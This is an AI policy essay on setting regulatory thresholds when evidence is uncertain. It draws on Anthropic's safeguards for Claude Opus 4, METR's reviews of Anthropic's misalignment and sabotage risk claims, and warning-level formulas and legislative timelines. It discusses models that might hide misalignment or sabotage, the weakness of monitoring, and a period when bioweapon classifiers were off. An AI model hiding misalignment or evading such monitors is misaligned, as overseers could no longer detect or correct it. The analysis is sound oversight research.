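Suppose a law requires extra security for any model that succeeds at a certain cyberattack at least 20% of the time. In testing, a model succeeds in three of 20 attempts, or 15%. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%, so the model's true success rate could be above or below 20%. A regulator would order the extra security if it required proof that the model is safe, but not if it required proof that the model is dangerous.

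More testing could settle the matter, but halving the distance between the model's success rate and the threshold quadruples the number of attempts needed. If the model kept succeeding 15% of the time, testers would need roughly 250 attempts to rule out a true success rate of 20%, compared with about 1,500 if it kept succeeding 18% of the time.

Developers can blur the difference between the two rules when they report a result. For example, in its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a doubling, which many readers would have taken to rule out a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic called a doubling plausible, and Brinsa writes that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. A developer in this position should publish the whole range, so readers can see that the threshold falls inside it.

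### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Such help was the threshold for requiring the protections, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether the model had reached it.

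Anthropic had begun preparing with the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was well below the threshold but had improved on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic expected later models to get close soon, so it decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not the protection proved necessary, partly to get practice. Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tests, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried.

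Anthropic did not treat Claude Sonnet 4 this way, because it improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold. Anthropic also determined that Opus 4 did not need the next, stricter set of protections. A rule of acting unless danger is ruled out works only if testers can clear most models like this, because otherwise it amounts to always acting.

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, which are models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. They sometimes blocked harmless questions and used a moderate amount of extra computing power. Anthropic also made the model harder to steal, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. If further tests showed that the protections were unnecessary, the company could switch them off. Adding them by mistake would therefore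 have done little harm, which is a large part of why it was reasonable to act on weak evidence, though the same evidence would not have justified shutting down the company's research for a year.

Although the decision to act came early, the protections did not apply everywhere at once. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers were introduced in May 2025 but did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors until April 2026. Contractors are easier to identify than members of the public, which limits the danger, but a regulator would have been wrong to assume that the classifiers covered everyone from the start.

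### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Misalignment is harder to rule out than a dangerous skill, because a misaligned model might hide it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The Next Web notes that the company had rated it very low in February. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it would very probably have noticed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds.

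Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was also that the risk in July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

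A person can consistently believe that a risk is low and deny that anyone has ruled it out. METR took a similar position in May on the risk from automated research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Most of the capability tests were saturated, so Anthropic's case rested largely on a survey of 16 employees.

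The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. A deeper investigation might have found stronger evidence of safety or more problems with the monitoring.

METR had relied on the models' limits before. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* accepted that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model was not capable enough. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it doubted several steps of Anthropic's argument.

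This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. To see how much, suppose that a model has a 2% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance of trying if it is able, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. These numbers are invented. The overall risk is

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If a later model is certainly able, the risk rises to 5%, even though its alignment and the safeguards are no worse. The developer could bring the risk back to 0.1% by reducing the chance that the model tries from 10% to 1% and the chance that the safeguards fail from 50% to 10%. It would need evidence for both improvements, and alignment and safeguards are the parts of the argument METR was least willing to rely on.

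Evidence that models are limited is also becoming scarce. In a June progress report, METR (2026) noted that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a job that would take people weeks. In the same month, METR could not set an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do, even with its hardest software tasks. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

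A regulator who accepts a safety argument based on a model's limits should therefore ask the developer to name the abilities the model must lack for the argument to hold, and the test results after which the argument would no longer be accepted. If a model reaches one of those results, the developer would need a new argument before using the model further, including inside the company.

### Setting a warning level below the threshold

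A safety margin reduces the need for perfect evidence. The developer or regulator sets a warning level below the threshold and starts to respond when a system reaches that warning level. The margin has to cover how much the ability can grow before the response is ready, plus any error in the measurement.

Let *I* be the time between tests, *L* the time a response takes and *D* the time in which the ability doubles. In the worst case, a system reaches the warning level just after a test, so nobody notices for a time *I*. If the true ability may be *e* times the measured one, then

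warning level = threshold / (*e* × 2^((*I* + *L*)/*D*))

Suppose the threshold is a 50% time horizon of one work month, or 167 hours. The developer tests every three months, needs six months to prepare safeguards, and may be underestimating the horizon by a factor of two. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon can grow 5.7-fold in those nine months combined. The warning level is then 167 / (2 × 5.7), or about 15 hours. With a seven-month doubling time, it is about 34 hours. GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 hours, is past both levels, so on these assumptions the developer should already be preparing.

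A lower warning level produces more false alarms, so it is worth finding ways to raise it. Testing every month instead of every three would raise it from 15 hours to about 22. Preparing the safeguards in advance, so that switching them on takes one month instead of six, would by itself raise it from 15 hours to about 39. Anthropic prepared this way in 2025, building its protections before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them.

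Testers should count the interval between tests from when employees start using a model, not from its public release. Brinsa points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation. A tester who sees only released models will therefore think the interval is shorter than it is.

A warning level can be well chosen even if the risk is still low when a system crosses it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models had posed a low catastrophic risk from automated research, even though they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic has since declared that threshold met, and the warning will have been useful if the company uses the remaining time to prepare.

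The formula also assumes steady growth, and Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its own risk assessment. Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, allowing for one jump of that size would make the margin almost four times as wide and cut the 15-hour warning level to about four hours. Nearly every recent model would then set off the warning. When a danger can jump like this, running inexpensive safeguards all the time makes more sense than relying on a warning.

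### How long laws take

Laws are much slower to take effect than a company's own safeguards. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law firm's summary, says the audits begin in 2028. Astra's horizon of 40 hours in September implies about 27 hours in July. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in the 18 months from July 2026 to the start of 2028. That 32-fold rise would bring it to roughly 870 hours, or five months of full-time work, by the time the audits start.

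Also in July, the European Union postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect sooner. The table starts from July 2026.

| Measure | Starts | Wait | Growth in horizon, 3.6-month doubling | Growth in horizon, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
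| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 6 months | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| EU high-risk duties, first group | 2 December 2027 | 17 months | 26-fold | 5-fold |
| Illinois audits | 2028 | 18 months | 32-fold | 6-fold |
| EU high-risk duties, second group | 2 August 2028 | 25 months | 123-fold | 12-fold |

A long wait is more serious for some of these than for others. The EU's high-risk duties mostly concern how people use a system. A biased tool for screening job applicants does harm whatever its time horizon, so the delay leaves people exposed to problems that already exist. The Illinois audits are meant to check the most advanced developers, so they lose more of their value if the models change greatly before the first audit. Some of the wait is useful because it allows time to write audit standards and train auditors. Other parts of the Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027.

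The full delay is longer than the table shows. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentioned that Illinois and New York were considering bills with annual third-party audits. The first audits in Illinois will therefore come at least two and a half years after legislators there took up the idea.

The warning-level formula shows why legislators can't make up for this by starting earlier. With an 18-month response, tests every three months and a 3.6-month doubling time, the warning level for a work-month threshold is about three hours, even if every measurement is exact. GPT-5 was at about that level in August 2025, and few legislatures would have passed an emergency law because a model could do three hours' worth of programming.

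Legislatures could instead pass laws early and let a test result trigger the most demanding duties. The state would approve auditors and standards in advance, and a developer would have to admit the auditors within, say, 60 days of a model reaching the warning level. A fixed start date would still be a useful backstop, because developers might delay or dispute the test.

### The costs of acting too early and too late

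Whether to act on uncertain evidence depends on the cost of the measure as well as on the probability of danger. In an example with invented numbers, there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If it has and nobody acts, the harm will be €1 billion, so the expected harm is €100 million. Either a narrow filter costing €10 million or a year-long halt to development costing €500 million would prevent all the harm.

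The filter is worth its cost, but the halt is not. In general, a measure is worthwhile if the probability of danger is greater than the measure's cost divided by the harm it would prevent. This threshold is 1% for the filter and 50% for the halt. A government could therefore require the filter until someone rules out the danger, and order the halt only once someone shows that the danger is probable. If the government can get better evidence in three months, it can require the filter in the meantime.

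The same example covers both sides of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. Waiting for proof means accepting the expected harm of €100 million, while acting early can entrench a measure that works badly. If the filter stopped only half the harm, the government would need a probability of 2% instead of 1% to justify using it. If a law also kept the filter running for ten years at €10 million a year, the required probability would rise to 20%, so the filter would not be worthwhile at 10%. An expiry date would make it easier to justify acting early.

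Supporters of acting before there is proof can point to Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote their report at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom. They argue that evidence-based policy should use predictions, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. Medicine can often wait for randomised trials, but AI testing is too immature to provide evidence that firm. They also use the history of the internet to argue that early design choices can shape a technology for a long time, so waiting has lasting consequences too.

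That last argument also supports caution, since a badly designed early rule can last just as long. Newsom had asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill. In his veto message he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Some of the most capable models now fall below the compute threshold in California's later law, which partly supports his objection.

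In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise the broader objection that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power in those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that make society more resilient whatever AI becomes.

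The expected-cost calculation can't settle this dispute, because it is very sensitive to guesses about extreme harm. If the possible harm were €1 trillion instead of €1 billion, even the €500 million halt would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.05%. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so the result would depend almost entirely on what the person calculating it already believed. Critics are right to reject a costly, permanent rule based on such a number. Their objection is much weaker against a narrow filter, or against duties to report incidents and give outside testers access, which cost little and produce the evidence that both sides lack.

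The critics' case against fixed numbers is stronger, and Bommasani and colleagues accept part of it. They call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise lawmakers to provide a way to update the number and to replace the measure itself.
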